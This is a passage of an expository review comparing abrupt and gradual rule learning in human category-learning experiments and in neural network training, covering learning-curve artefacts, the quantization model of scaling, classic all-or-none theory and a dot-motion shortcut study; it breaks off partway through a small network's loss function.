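# Abrupt and gradual learning of task rules in people and neural networks

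## What a learning curve shows and what it hides

Abrupt learning is a rapid rise in performance after a long stretch with little or no improvement. People show it when they work out the rule behind a sorting task. They guess for a while, then get nearly everything right within a few attempts. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems, sometimes improve in much the same way during training. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers both study abrupt learning with learning curves, which plot performance against practice. Practice means attempts at the task for a person and training steps for a network, whose learning curve is usually called a training curve.

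In many of these studies, the learner has to find a task rule, which is a relation between inputs and correct answers that covers every case, including new ones. For example, "striped bugs are bad" is a task rule, but a list of ten labeled bugs is not, because it doesn't cover an eleventh bug.

### Trials and training steps

Practice in a category-learning experiment consists of trials, in which the participant sees a stimulus, assigns it to a category, and gets feedback. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) describes a task in which participants sort striped patches, whose bars differ in width and tilt, into category A or category B. They have to discover from the feedback which feature matters. Guessing gives 50% correct on average, but scores over a few trials vary widely. Someone who guesses on six trials will get at least five right about 11% of the time. One person's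 curve over short blocks of trials is therefore jagged, which is the main reason researchers average over people.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. In one training step, the training program draws a batch of examples, runs the network on them and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent. A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its loss on a token is normally minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A loss of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, and a loss of 1 to 37%.

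As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn and not what they learn, so anyone who wants to know what a network has learned must test it. Checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at particular points in training, make this easier because researchers can give them new tests years later. Researchers can't save a human participant's mind partway through an experiment and test it later in the same way.

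Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples used in training, and test accuracy is the share on examples kept out of it. Only test accuracy indicates whether a network has learned the rule, because a large enough network can reach 100% training accuracy by memorising the examples while its test accuracy stays at chance.

### When a change counts as abrupt

A plateau is a stretch of practice in which measured performance barely changes. The transition width is the number of trials or steps performance then takes to move from near its old level to near its new one. Learning is abrupt when the transition width is short compared with the plateau before it. A person who guesses for 120 trials and becomes almost perfect over the next six learns abruptly, because the transition is one twentieth as long as the plateau. A person who guesses for only six trials before making the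 same improvement does not learn abruptly in this sense, although the two curves rise equally steeply. The ratio of transition width to plateau length has no units, so it can be used to compare a person who needs a hundred trials with a network that needs a hundred thousand steps. Abruptness is a matter of degree, with no natural cut-off.

Whether learning looks abrupt or gradual depends on the scale of the time axis. Suppose a network stays on a plateau for 10,000 steps, then improves over the next 10,000. On a linear axis, the rise is as long as the plateau. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the plateau spans four factors of ten and the rise less than a third of one, so the same improvement looks abrupt.

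Widely spaced measurements can also make a slow change look like a jump. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested language models at checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens of training apart. A skill that formed between two checkpoints will look like a jump, whether it took 19 billion tokens or one billion. Similarly, when people's results are grouped into blocks of six trials, the learning curve can't show how quickly a change happened within a block.

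The choice of measure can change the date of a jump as well as its apparent width. Liu and colleagues gave models 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and dated each skill by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed level. Skills appeared in a similar order across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. Agreement fell substantially when they instead dated each skill by when a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They attribute this to weak models, which can reach a fraction of a poor best score early without being able to do the task.

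Writers on AI also use "sudden" for three different things. The first is a jump over practice within one learner, which is the sense defined above. The second is a jump across model sizes, where small networks fail at a task and a larger one succeeds, and perhaps nobody tracked their performance during training. The third is a jump produced by the scoring rule, as when all-or-nothing marking turns steady gains into a step. One kind of jump does not imply another. For example, a large model may have slowly gained, over its whole training, an ability that every smaller model lacks.

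### Averages over people

Suppose ten learners each complete ten blocks of trials. Each learner guesses, scoring 50%, until they discover the rule, and scores 100% from then on. One learner discovers it in each block. After the first block, one learner scores 100% and nine score 50%, so the group mean is 55%. The mean then rises by 5 points per block until it reaches 100%. After the fifth block it is 75%, a score that no individual learner ever had. The group curve is a straight line, without the plateau and jump in each learner's own curve.

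Ten other learners who each improve steadily, by 5 points a block, would produce exactly the same mean line. The average is therefore not evidence of either gradual or sudden learning. The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that a mean curve could come from an endless variety of individual curves, and Smith and Ell make the same point about rule learning. They simulated 50 learners over 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner jumped from near 50% to near 100% at a block drawn at random from a wide range, but the mean rose smoothly.

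There is reason to expect real rule learners to resemble those simulated ones. In the "rule-plus-exception" model of Nosofsky and colleagues, people try simple rules and drop them when they fail. *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)* notes that individual curves should therefore have abrupt steps, at points that vary from person to person. The human data that Smith and Ell reanalysed fit this prediction well. When they aligned each participant's curve on the block where success began, average accuracy rose from about 55% before that block to about 96% after it.

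Smoothing over time can also erase features, even without averaging over people. Analysts often use a moving window, which makes each point on the curve the mean of neighbouring trials. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, the conventional analysis of 20 subjects used a moving window that spanned the breaks between sessions, producing a smooth S-shaped curve that masked the effects of those breaks.

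### Averages over skills

Even a single network's training curve can hide abrupt learning, because it usually plots aggregate loss, which is averaged over all the training data and so over many separate skills. Suppose one skill governs 0.1% of the tokens, and the network acquires it abruptly, so that the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The probability of the right answer on those tokens rises from under 1% to more than a third, but aggregate loss falls by only 0.001 × 4, or 0.004, for example from 3.000 to 2.996. If the network acquired a thousand such skills at different times, aggregate loss would fall by 4 in total without one visible step.

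*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea to explain scaling laws, in which aggregate loss falls as a power of a network's size, its data or its training time. The theory assumes that what a network learns comes in discrete pieces, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. It also assumes that the network learns the most frequently used pieces first, and that the frequencies follow a power law.

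The derivation is short. Rank the skills from most to least used, and let the chance that a random example needs skill k be proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number. An example has loss b if the network lacks the skill it needs and a lower loss a if the network has it. After n skills, the loss above the floor a is (b − a) times the combined frequency of all the skills still missing. That sum shrinks roughly as n^−α, which gives

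L(n) ≈ a + c · n^−α

where c is a constant. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes about 24% of the loss above the floor. Every new skill still makes a step in the curve, but the steps shrink fast: the hundredth is some 630 times smaller than the first. If each skill takes up a fixed number of weights, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and loss falls as a power of size. If rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn, loss also falls as a power of training time.

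The theory works for data built to suit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether the sum of a particular three bits out of 100 was odd or even. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law. Loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the overall loss declined smoothly.

The results on real text were less clear. In the Pythia language models, which ranged here from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens draws on many quanta. Almost any gradual curve could be explained that way, however, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is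 probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. The curves plot loss against model size, so they are not evidence that learning jumps with practice.

### What researchers have found since

The largest test on real text does follow training over time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual tokens at successive checkpoints. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped, then levelled off again. They fitted an S-shaped function to each token's curve, with one parameter for when the loss dropped and another for how sharply. When they aligned the drops in time, the curves had much the same shape. They could reconstruct how fast aggregate loss fell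 from the distribution of drop times alone. They found similar results in more than 110 runs that varied the amount of data and the size of the model, up to 6 billion weights.

The timing of the drops in loss seems to be real. In the examples Wang and colleagues compared across three independent runs, loss on the same token dropped at about the same point, which makes noise a less likely explanation. When they gave more weight to text whose tokens were due to drop in loss during a chosen interval, loss on held-out text fell 11% faster. It is less certain that the drops are abrupt, because an S-shaped function fits a gradual decline as well as a sudden one, and it picks out only the main drop on each token.

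Even the curve for a single token can be an average over skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a network with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped output digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit (hundreds, tens and so on) but not the skill of carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of cases involved a carry. They then split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved, and grouped the digits again. Now 97% of cases in the best group involved a carry, and about a third of the groups had their turning point after the ordinary loss had gone flat. The method dates a change by its point of greatest acceleration, which every curve has, so it too is better evidence of when a change happened than of whether it was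 abrupt. They have applied the method only to small models.

A direct comparison of widths is available only for artificial puzzles. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 odd-or-even tasks and found that the transition in aggregate loss was 22.6 times broader than that of the median task. In their revised account of the order of learning, the time a skill takes is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the network can already do. Among tasks of equal complexity, the network learned frequent ones earlier (rank correlation −0.80). Loss on a task that needed two skills fell in two steps, with a plateau halfway. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on natural language, and they leave open whether complex skills are learned in a single step.

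The quantization model is still in use; *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, derives from it a scaling law for training on limited text. A competing model, "Domino" in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), keeps the discrete skills but predicts that loss falls at the same rate with network size as with training steps, whereas the quantization model predicts a faster fall with size. Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, instead attributes smooth scaling to interference between the many features that a network packs into a limited width, and to the averaging out of errors across its layers. If an explanation of that kind is right, total loss can fall smoothly even if it isn't the sum of many small jumps, so evidence for the jumps has to come from the curves of individual skills.

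## People discovering a category rule

Evidence about jumps in human learning has to come from the answers of individual learners. Psychologists began to analyse those answers closely in the 1960s, mostly with a task called concept identification. The experimenter shows cards one at a time, each with a figure that varies in a few two-valued features, such as shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and number of lines inside (one or two). The participant calls each card Alpha or Beta and then sees the right answer. Only one feature determines the category, so a participant who guesses or follows the wrong feature gets about half the cards right.

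The experimenters told participants that a rule existed and described every feature that could matter. With five features, and two ways to match each feature's values to Alpha and Beta, there were only ten single-feature rules. Discovering the rule therefore meant searching a short list, a much smaller task than training a neural network from random weights.

### The all-or-none theory

The psychologists Gordon Bower and Tom Trabasso proposed that people solve such problems in one step. In their theory, the learner tests one hypothesis at a time, such as "red cards are Alpha". The learner keeps it until it leads to an error, then draws a new hypothesis at random from the whole pool, including those that have already failed. The new hypothesis is correct with probability c, in which case the learner makes no more errors. If each feature has a weight for how noticeable it is, c is the weight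 of the relevant feature divided by the total weight of all the features.

Suppose c is 0.1. The chance of solving the problem at the first error is 0.1, at the second 0.9 × 0.1, and at the k-th error

c(1 − c)^(k−1)

The mean of this distribution is 1/c, so learners make ten errors on average. A guesser is wrong on half the trials, so ten errors take about 20 trials. By their seventh error, 52% of learners have solved the problem, while 12% still haven't solved it after their twentieth. All learners have the same c, so this wide spread is due to chance.

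The chance of success also stays the same after every error. Someone who has made 30 errors without finding the rule can expect to make ten more, the same number as a beginner. If the theory is right, a learner's past answers can't be used to predict when they will find the rule.

The theory predicts that accuracy before the solution is flat at 50%, and early results matched this. In *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem*, Trabasso and Bower (1964) reported that presolution curves from several studies were uniformly flat at that level. In *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, Suppes and Ginsberg (1963) worked out a related test for experiments with children. If nothing changes before learning, the correct answers up to that point should be scattered like heads in a series of coin tosses.

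The 1964 experiment extended the theory to a task with two rules. Forty college students sorted cards into four categories, where colour and shape each decided half of the answer. A person is right 25% of the time knowing neither rule, 50% knowing one, and 100% knowing both. Two other groups of 40 learned only one half, because the experimenter told them the other. Multiplying the accuracies of these two groups gave a prediction of 18.37 errors per person on the full task, and the actual figure was 18.65. This test shows that people learned the halves independently, but the result would be the same whether they learned each half suddenly or gradually.

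A side result supports the idea that luck matters more than ability. How quickly students learned the colour half was almost uncorrelated with how quickly they learned the shape half (r = 0.05). If some students had been better at finding rules, those who learned one half quickly should have tended to learn the other quickly too.

### An experiment that changed the theory

Random drawing from the whole pool implies that people remember nothing about the hypotheses they have rejected. *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification* (Trabasso and Bower, 1966) tested this assumption with 220 students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

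In the critical condition, the rule alternated between two features, the shape of the figure and the position of a dot. The experimenter told the participant about the first error, but called the second "correct" and switched the rule to the other feature without saying so. For example, if the dot decided the category and the participant's second error was to call a circle Alpha, the experimenter accepted the answer, and from then on circles were Alpha and triangles were Beta. On the second error after that, the rule switched back to the dot.

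Under the original theory, this task should have been easy. Suppose the dot is relevant. If the participant happens to pick the correct version of the dot rule after an error, the problem is solved. If the participant picks shape instead, that hypothesis will soon produce a wrong answer, but the experimenter hides this error and changes the rule to match the hypothesis. Because either choice leads to success, people should have learned as fast as a comparison group for whom shape and dot position always agreed, so that either feature gave the right answer.

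| Condition | People | Solved | Mean errors they were told about | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and dot both relevant | 90 | 99% | 4.14 | 0.239 |
| Shape only | 45 | 96% | 5.87 | 0.164 |
| Dot only | 45 | 96% | 10.13 | 0.095 |
| Rule moving between shape and dot | 40 | 90% | 6.75 | 0.135 |

In the fixed conditions, people learned at a rate of 0.239 when shape and dot were both relevant, close to the 0.259 predicted by adding the separate rates for shape and dot. But they learned the moving rule at little more than half the predicted rate, a difference too large to put down to chance.

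Trabasso and Bower concluded that people have some memory after all. In their revised theory, a learner who has just made an error compares the current card with the one before. If both are red but the first was Alpha and the second is Beta, colour can't be the rule, so the learner sets colour aside for the next few errors and then forgets having done so. This check never removes the right feature when the rule is fixed, but when the rule moves it can remove a feature that is about to become relevant, which explains the slower learning. Simulations of 40 learners at a time matched the real data best when features stayed set aside for three or four errors. Trabasso and Bower had chosen the revision partly to fit this experiment, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

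The revision also had to account for an earlier finding that is harder to reconcile with gradual learning. Bower and Trabasso had reversed the answers partway through the task, so that if red had been Alpha it became Beta. People who had not yet solved the problem made about as many errors before solving it as people whose answers never changed. If they had been slowly strengthening a link between "red" and "Alpha", the reversal should have caused more errors.

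Other researchers found that a period of random feedback slowed people down afterwards by about the same amount whether it lasted 4 trials or 60. People seem to carry forward only a short list of recently rejected features, which doesn't keep growing. This is a very small amount of hidden progress, meaning a change inside the learner that brings them closer to finding the rule before their performance improves.

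Under the revised theory, people still find the solution suddenly. In the 1966 data, accuracy before the last error was 52.4%, slightly but significantly above 50%, and did not rise significantly over the last ten trials. But this flat accuracy is weaker evidence of sudden learning than it seems, because any wrong single-feature rule gives about 50% correct, however many wrong rules the learner has left to eliminate. A learner could therefore rule out possibilities steadily and still appear to be guessing until the last error.

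Berger (1974), in *Measures of Information Processing in Concept Identification*, measured how much information 34 undergraduates held at each stage of a problem and found that most tried to keep track of all the features at once. This casts doubt on the idea that people test one hypothesis at a time, although the jump in accuracy doesn't depend on that idea.

### Lining people up by when they succeed

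Because learners succeed at different times, a group average taken from the start of practice hides their jumps. The psychologist Keith Hayes proposed the backward learning curve in 1953 to get round this problem. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a criterion for success, such as at least five correct answers in every block of six trials, kept up over a long run.
2. For each participant, find the block where the successful run begins and call it Block 0.
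3. Number that participant's other blocks from there, so that the block just before is Block −1 and the one before that is Block −2.
4. Average across participants at each of these new numbers.

If someone scores 3, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5, 6 and 6, and stays around that level, their Block 0 is the fifth block. Someone else's might be the thirtieth. The average at Block −1 then combines the first person's score on the fourth block with the second person's score on the twenty-ninth. The averaged curve jumps if both people's scores jumped, and slopes upwards if both improved slowly.

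Researchers have also used the last error as the reference point, as in *Mathematical concept formation in children*, which looks only at responses before that error. Both versions discard the plateau's length, because they line up people who searched briefly with people who searched for a long time. They show how wide the transition is, but judging whether it is abrupt also requires knowing how long each person spent on the plateau.

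Smith and Ell found the human jump described earlier by applying this method to two existing datasets. In one, people sorted the striped patches, and accuracy averaged .56 before Block 0 and .97 from then on. Accuracy rose by .40 between the last block before criterion and the first block after it. In the other dataset, from *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning* by Smith, Boomer and colleagues, people sorted rectangles that differed in size and in the density of their lit pixels. Accuracy averaged .55 before criterion and .96 after, and rose by .38 between the blocks on either side of it. The transition took no more than about a dozen trials.

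### How a backward curve can create a jump

The criterion can produce part of this rise. Block −1 can't contain five or six correct answers, because then the successful run would have started earlier. The blocks after criterion can't contain fewer than five, because then the run would have ended. Sorting blocks this way lowers the average before criterion and raises it afterward.

The effect can be large. A person with a constant 75% chance of being right on each trial would average 59% in six-trial blocks with four or fewer correct answers and 89% in blocks with five or six. If this person had a long enough run by chance, the backward curve would show a jump of 30 percentage points without any learning.

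Smith and Ell used a simulation to estimate how much of the human jump could be an artefact of this kind. They created 676 types of hypothetical learner, with true accuracy from .50 to .75 before the change and from .75 to 1 after it, and ran each type 10,000 times through 100 blocks of six trials. They then looked up which true accuracies produced the scores that people obtained. The measured score of .55 before criterion matched a true accuracy of about .56, and the measured .96 after criterion matched one of about .96, so almost all of the human rise of .41 was real.

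The artefact is small for people because they start near chance. Someone with a true accuracy of .56 gets five or more right in only about 18% of blocks, so removing those blocks lowers the expected score at Block −1 by just .06 or .07. This suggests that the rise of .40 between adjacent blocks is slightly exaggerated. The averages over the whole periods before and after criterion are more reliable, because most blocks in the earlier period come before Block −1, and the criterion doesn't rule out an occasional good score in those blocks.

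### Two gradual models that failed

A large jump is a problem for models of category learning that improve by small adjustments. Smith and Ell tested two well-known ones on the striped-patch task.

ALCOVE, which the psychologist John Kruschke published in 1992, is an exemplar model. It stores the examples it has been shown and classifies a new one by its similarity to them. With practice, it uses gradient descent to adjust how strongly each stored example counts towards each category and how much attention each feature gets. Smith and Ell ran it with 8,960 combinations of its four parameters, taking the ranges from published studies of human learning.

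Researchers can stop a model from learning, which they can't do with a human participant. Smith and Ell saved ALCOVE's state just before and just after criterion, switched off learning, and ran each frozen copy for 100 more blocks. The long run showed each copy's true accuracy without sorting good blocks from bad ones.

ALCOVE's accuracy appeared to jump from about .6 to above criterion, but the frozen copies showed that its true accuracy had already been high in the block before, so the real change was very small. With the settings that best fitted the rectangle data, true accuracy was also above .90 before ALCOVE reached criterion. ALCOVE also differed from people in that its accuracy was far better than chance in earlier blocks.

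COVIS is a more interesting case because it has a system for learning rules. *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* describes COVIS as two competing systems, one that learns explicit rules and depends on the frontal part of the brain, and one that learns habits of response through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Smith and Ell tested only the rule system, which picks a feature, such as bar width, and places a cut-off along it, so that wide bars go in one category and narrow bars in the other. Across 23,040 combinations of settings, they found the same small true transitions as in ALCOVE.

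COVIS can switch abruptly from one feature to another, but it has to learn where to put the cut-off gradually, by a form of gradient descent, which makes it harder for the model to produce jumps. Smith and Ell suggest that it might do better with two-valued features, like those on Bower and Trabasso's cards, where there is hardly any cut-off to learn.

They conclude that "Humans descend no gradient in rule-based tasks," but their evidence is narrower than that. They tested ALCOVE and the rule system of COVIS, at settings typical of published work, on one task with continuously varying features. They did not test the other half of COVIS, and they say that descendants of ALCOVE with better attention mechanisms might succeed. They extend the conclusion to incremental learning algorithms in category models generally by arguing from how such models work. The conclusion does not carry over to neural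 networks with several layers, in which gradient descent can produce a sudden switch, as the next section's experiment with 99 networks shows.

### Similar tasks that people learn gradually

People learn some categories without finding a rule. In an information-integration task, the right answer depends on combining two features that have no common unit, such as the width of a patch's bars and their tilt. On a graph with width on one axis and tilt on the other, the two categories lie on either side of a diagonal line. A rule like "wide bars are A" is easy to put into words, but the rule for this task, "A if the width exceeds some amount that depends on the tilt", is hard to apply when looking at a patch.

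Researchers can turn a rule-based task into an information-integration task by rotating all the examples 45 degrees on this graph. The categories keep their size, shape and separation, and only the direction of the boundary changes. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* (Ashby, 2026) gives one standard example, in which the diagonal boundary sorts 99.7% of stimuli correctly and the best single-feature rule sorts 82%. Most people begin with a single-feature rule and eventually move to a strategy that uses both features.

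People don't always abandon a single-feature rule, even when it works poorly. In two experiments with a total of ten participants, the categories overlapped so much that the best possible accuracy was 69%, and the best single-feature rule reached 56%. About 70% of the participants were still using a single-feature rule at the end. People seem strongly inclined to look for rules, which may be one reason sudden learning is so common in the laboratory.

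Rotating the boundary changes both how easily people can describe it and how many features they need, since the diagonal task needs two and the rule-based task only one. *Conceptual anchoring dissociates implicit and explicit category learning* (2022) made a cleaner comparison using two matched exclusive-or tasks, in which neither feature predicts the category on its own. For instance, category A might contain white squares and black triangles, and category B black squares and white triangles. Half of the squares and half of the white shapes are then in A, so the learner needs both colour and shape.

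The two versions had the same structure, but only one used stimuli with conceptual content that people could easily put into words. People learned that version suddenly and could state the rule afterwards. They learned the other, purely perceptual version more gradually and could say little about it. Since both versions required combining two features in the same way, the number of features can't explain the difference. But meaningful stimuli may also be easier to remember or tell apart, which would help any kind of learner.

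Being able to name the features also mattered in *Comparing methods of category learning* (Morgan and Johansen, 2020), in which participants sorted drawings of rocket ships. In the first experiment, the ships differed in wing width, stripe length and booster size, and many people failed to learn the exclusive-or categories in 320 trials. Learning improved in the second experiment, which used features that were easier to tell apart in words, such as a blue or green stripe and a pointed or rounded cone, and gave the categories shorter names.

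The researchers also fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's results. Most people who learned the exclusive-or categories improved very rapidly, but a few improved gradually, although everyone had the same task and kind of ships. When people reported a correct rule at the end, their answers confirmed that they had learned the task, but reports of memorising individual ships were a less reliable guide. A gradual curve may therefore reflect a person's strategy as well as the kind of task.

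### Same average, different learners

Schlegelmilch, Dinu and colleagues (2025) tried to control participants' strategy directly in *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*. Each of their 44 participants did two tasks of 160 trials. On each trial, the participant saw two pictures, of butterflies in one task and humanoid figures in the other, and chose the one more likely to earn money. The pictures varied in three two-valued features. Feedback was misleading on 20% of trials, so a single unexpected result did not prove a hypothesis wrong.

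In the rule task, an exclusive-or rule on two of the features identified the rewarded pictures, and the third was irrelevant. The memorisation task had no such rule, so participants had to learn the pictures individually. The experimenters told participants which strategy to use and let them practise it first, but did not reveal the rule.

The average learning curves for the rule task and the memorisation task were almost identical, and people solved them after a similar number of trials. But once a person began to do better than guessing, accuracy rose much faster in the rule task. Schlegelmilch and colleagues estimated when each person first did better than guessing and when that person reached 80% accuracy. The average gap between these two points was 5.34 trials in the rule task and 28.14 in the memorisation task.

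This comparison has two limits. First, because people followed instructions, it shows how the two strategies unfold but not which one people would choose. Second, each person's accuracy in the memorisation task is an average over pictures, so it could rise slowly even if the person learned each picture in a single step. In 1961, Bower had already applied an all-or-none model to memorised pairs of items.

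Eye-tracking showed that people in the rule task looked less at the irrelevant feature only after they had solved the problem. If they had been testing one or two features at a time, they should have looked selectively during the search as well. Schlegelmilch and colleagues take this as evidence that attention follows discovery. The result fits Berger's finding that most people try to follow every feature at once, and it conflicts with the idea that learners concentrate on a single hypothesis. However, people can look at a feature and ignore it, so where they look is an imperfect guide to what they are considering.

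Their Category Abstraction Learning model, or CAL, could reproduce the difference in the curves. It has one module for rules and another for memorising examples. The rule module first learns a simple rule, such as "square antennae earn money", and keeps a running tally of when the rule succeeds and fails, giving more weight to recent results. It uses the tally to learn the conditions under which the rule should be reversed. Performance can then improve abruptly even though the tally changes gradually.

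CAL partly meets Smith and Ell's call for a new kind of model. Its learning curves, like people's, were steeper in the rule task than in the memorisation task, but the difference was only about half as large (0.52 against 0.99 on a logarithmic scale). The model also used separate versions adapted to each task and fitted to each participant. It shows that gradual changes inside a learner can produce fairly sudden improvement, but it does not prove that people learn this way.

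### One learning system or two

Many psychologists take these contrasts as evidence that people have two learning systems. On this view, one system uses attention and conscious memory to search for rules that people can put into words. The other gradually links stimuli to responses, much as people learn a physical skill. This theory predicts sudden learning in rule-based tasks and slower learning elsewhere.

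Ashby, who helped develop COVIS, calls the evidence for multiple systems overwhelming. Most of it concerns what helps or disrupts learning:

- People and monkeys learn rule-based tasks faster than the rotated versions, while pigeons and rats learn both at the same rate.
- Delaying feedback by as little as 2.5 seconds impairs learning in information-integration tasks, but a delay of 10 seconds doesn't affect rule-based learning.
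- A second task that occupies working memory interferes much more with rule-based learning than with information-integration learning.

*Categorization* explains that an animal with little capacity for rules should learn the two versions equally fast, because the categories differ only by a rotation. Macaques were a plausible example because their frontal cortex is relatively smaller than a human's, but, like people, they learned the rule-based version more easily.

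The study that Smith and Ell took their rectangles from extended the feedback result. Smith and colleagues withheld all feedback until the end of each block, then gave the positive results together and the negative results together. People could still learn a rule, presumably because they could keep it in mind until the results came. But they could no longer learn the information-integration categories, and instead used rules that suited the task poorly.

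Supporters of a single system reject that conclusion, as Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019) did in a direct reply, *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems*. One problem with such comparisons is that a single-feature rule is less demanding to learn than a diagonal boundary. A person waiting for feedback need only remember "wide bars are A" in one task, but might have to remember the width and tilt of several patches in the other. A single learning system with limited memory could then fail on the harder task and succeed on the easier one.

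This reply is weaker against the working-memory result. If the diagonal task were just a harder version of the rule-based task, an extra memory load should impair performance on it at least as much, but the load impairs it less. Ashby argues that differences in difficulty can't account for the findings and that no single-system theory explains all of them. The matched exclusive-or tasks also support the case for two systems, because when people stopped getting feedback after each trial, they kept performing well only on the version they had learned suddenly.

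The shape of the learning curve is much less decisive about whether people have one learning system or two. A single system can produce both sudden and gradual curves if some tasks have one thing to discover and others have many. Smith and Ell's results don't settle the question either. Their analysis counts against ALCOVE, a single-system model, but the rule system of COVIS, the leading two-system theory, failed in the same way. Smith and Ell accept that people may use both rule learning and exemplar learning to categorise, and say only that ALCOVE can't fully explain categorisation.

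*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* explores the possibility that one mechanism can learn in two ways. Its neural networks can either use examples in their current input, without changing their weights, or learn more slowly by changing the weights. The work starts from the finding that people learn rule-based categories better when examples are grouped into blocks, by 0.47 standard deviations, and rotated categories better when examples are mixed, by 0.33. If a single network can show the same pattern, two ways of learning need not imply two separate systems in the brain.

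## A hidden shortcut found by 99 people and 99 networks

The failures of ALCOVE and COVIS left open whether any learner that improves by small adjustments could match the jumps that people make. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave 99 people and 99 very small neural networks versions of the same task, which contained an unannounced shortcut. Earlier studies had found that people discover such shortcuts suddenly, that only some people discover them, and that the wait varies widely. The researchers wanted to see whether gradient descent could produce all three features at once.

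### The dot-motion task

On each trial, the participant saw a cloud of 200 moving dots, either all orange or all purple. Some dots drifted together along one of the screen's two diagonals, and the rest moved in random directions. The participant pressed X for one diagonal and M for the other, then saw a happy or sad face as feedback. The share of dots that moved together, called the coherence, set the difficulty. At 45% coherence the direction was easy to see, and at 5% it was barely visible.

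For the first four blocks of 100 trials, only motion predicted the answer and colour varied at random. From the fifth block on, the answer was X for every orange cloud and M for every purple one. The experimenters didn't announce the change, and judging the motion still worked as well as before. But colour was always easy to see, so anyone who used it could get even the hardest trials right. Participants had 400 trials to discover this. The experimenters then asked what they had noticed, told them the colour rule, and had them use it for one last block.

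Unlike Bower and Trabasso's participants, people here already had a method that worked and no reason to look for another. Their plateau shows up only on the hardest trials. At the two lowest coherence levels, they scored 60% and 63% before colour became useful and did not improve from the third block to the fourth. A later leap on those trials therefore had to come from using colour rather than from judging motion better.

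The sample was selective. Another 96 people did not continue because they failed to reach 85% on the easier motion trials by the fourth block, and 34 dropped out or had technical problems. Löwe and colleagues note that earlier studies without such a filter found similar switches.

### How people switched

To measure suddenness, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials and calculated its slope at the steepest point:

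slope = m(y_max − y_min)/4

Here y_min and y_max are the levels before and after the rise, and m sets how quickly the curve rises between them. Chance fluctuations can also produce a steep slope, so a control group of 20 people did the same task, but colour never became predictive. A switch counted as sudden if its slope, corrected for how well the curve fitted, was steeper than any in the control group.

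By this test, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly. Their accuracy on the hardest trials rose from 62% in the half-block before the switch to 83% in the half-block after it. Their response times also fell from 972 to 819 milliseconds, which is a useful check because the curve fitting did not use response times. The switch came an average of 130 trials after colour became predictive, with a standard deviation of 95. Some people switched almost at once and others after about 300 trials. Many of the transitions took only a few trials, or 15 to 30 seconds.

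The slope depends on both how far and how quickly accuracy rose, so a large, fairly fast improvement can pass the same test as a small, instantaneous one.

People's later reports only partly matched the curves. Fifty-seven people said they had used colour, and in the last block before they were asked, they had scored 91% on the hardest trials, against 69% for everyone else. Of the 49 people who switched suddenly, 39 reported using colour and ten did not. The other 18 who reported using colour showed no sudden switch, though some of them may have come to rely on it gradually.

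Two further experiments, reported in Löwe's (2024) doctoral thesis *Insight under the learning lens*, tested whether something in the design had prompted the switches. In the first, participants learned the motion rule from instructions and got no feedback after individual trials, and the hardest clouds moved entirely at random. About a fifth of people still switched suddenly, though the exact rate is uncertain because the thesis reports 6 of 29 but gives the sample as 61. So feedback is not necessary, but the lower rate suggests that it helps. In the second experiment, 29 people saw no very hard trials until the sixth block. They ended at 89% on the hardest trials, the same as people who had seen such trials from the start, so frustration with hard trials did not make people look for a shortcut.

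### A network with four adjustable numbers

Each network had two inputs, x_m for motion and x_c for colour. Both were positive or negative numbers, and the sign pointed towards one answer or the other. The network multiplied each input by a weight w and by a second adjustable number, a gate g, and answered according to the sign of the total:

ŷ = sign(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + η)

The term η is random noise. A gate near zero shuts its input out, however large the weight beside it. Training reduced this loss, where y is the correct answer, +1 or −1:

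L = ½(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + η − y)² + λ(|g_m| + |g_c|)

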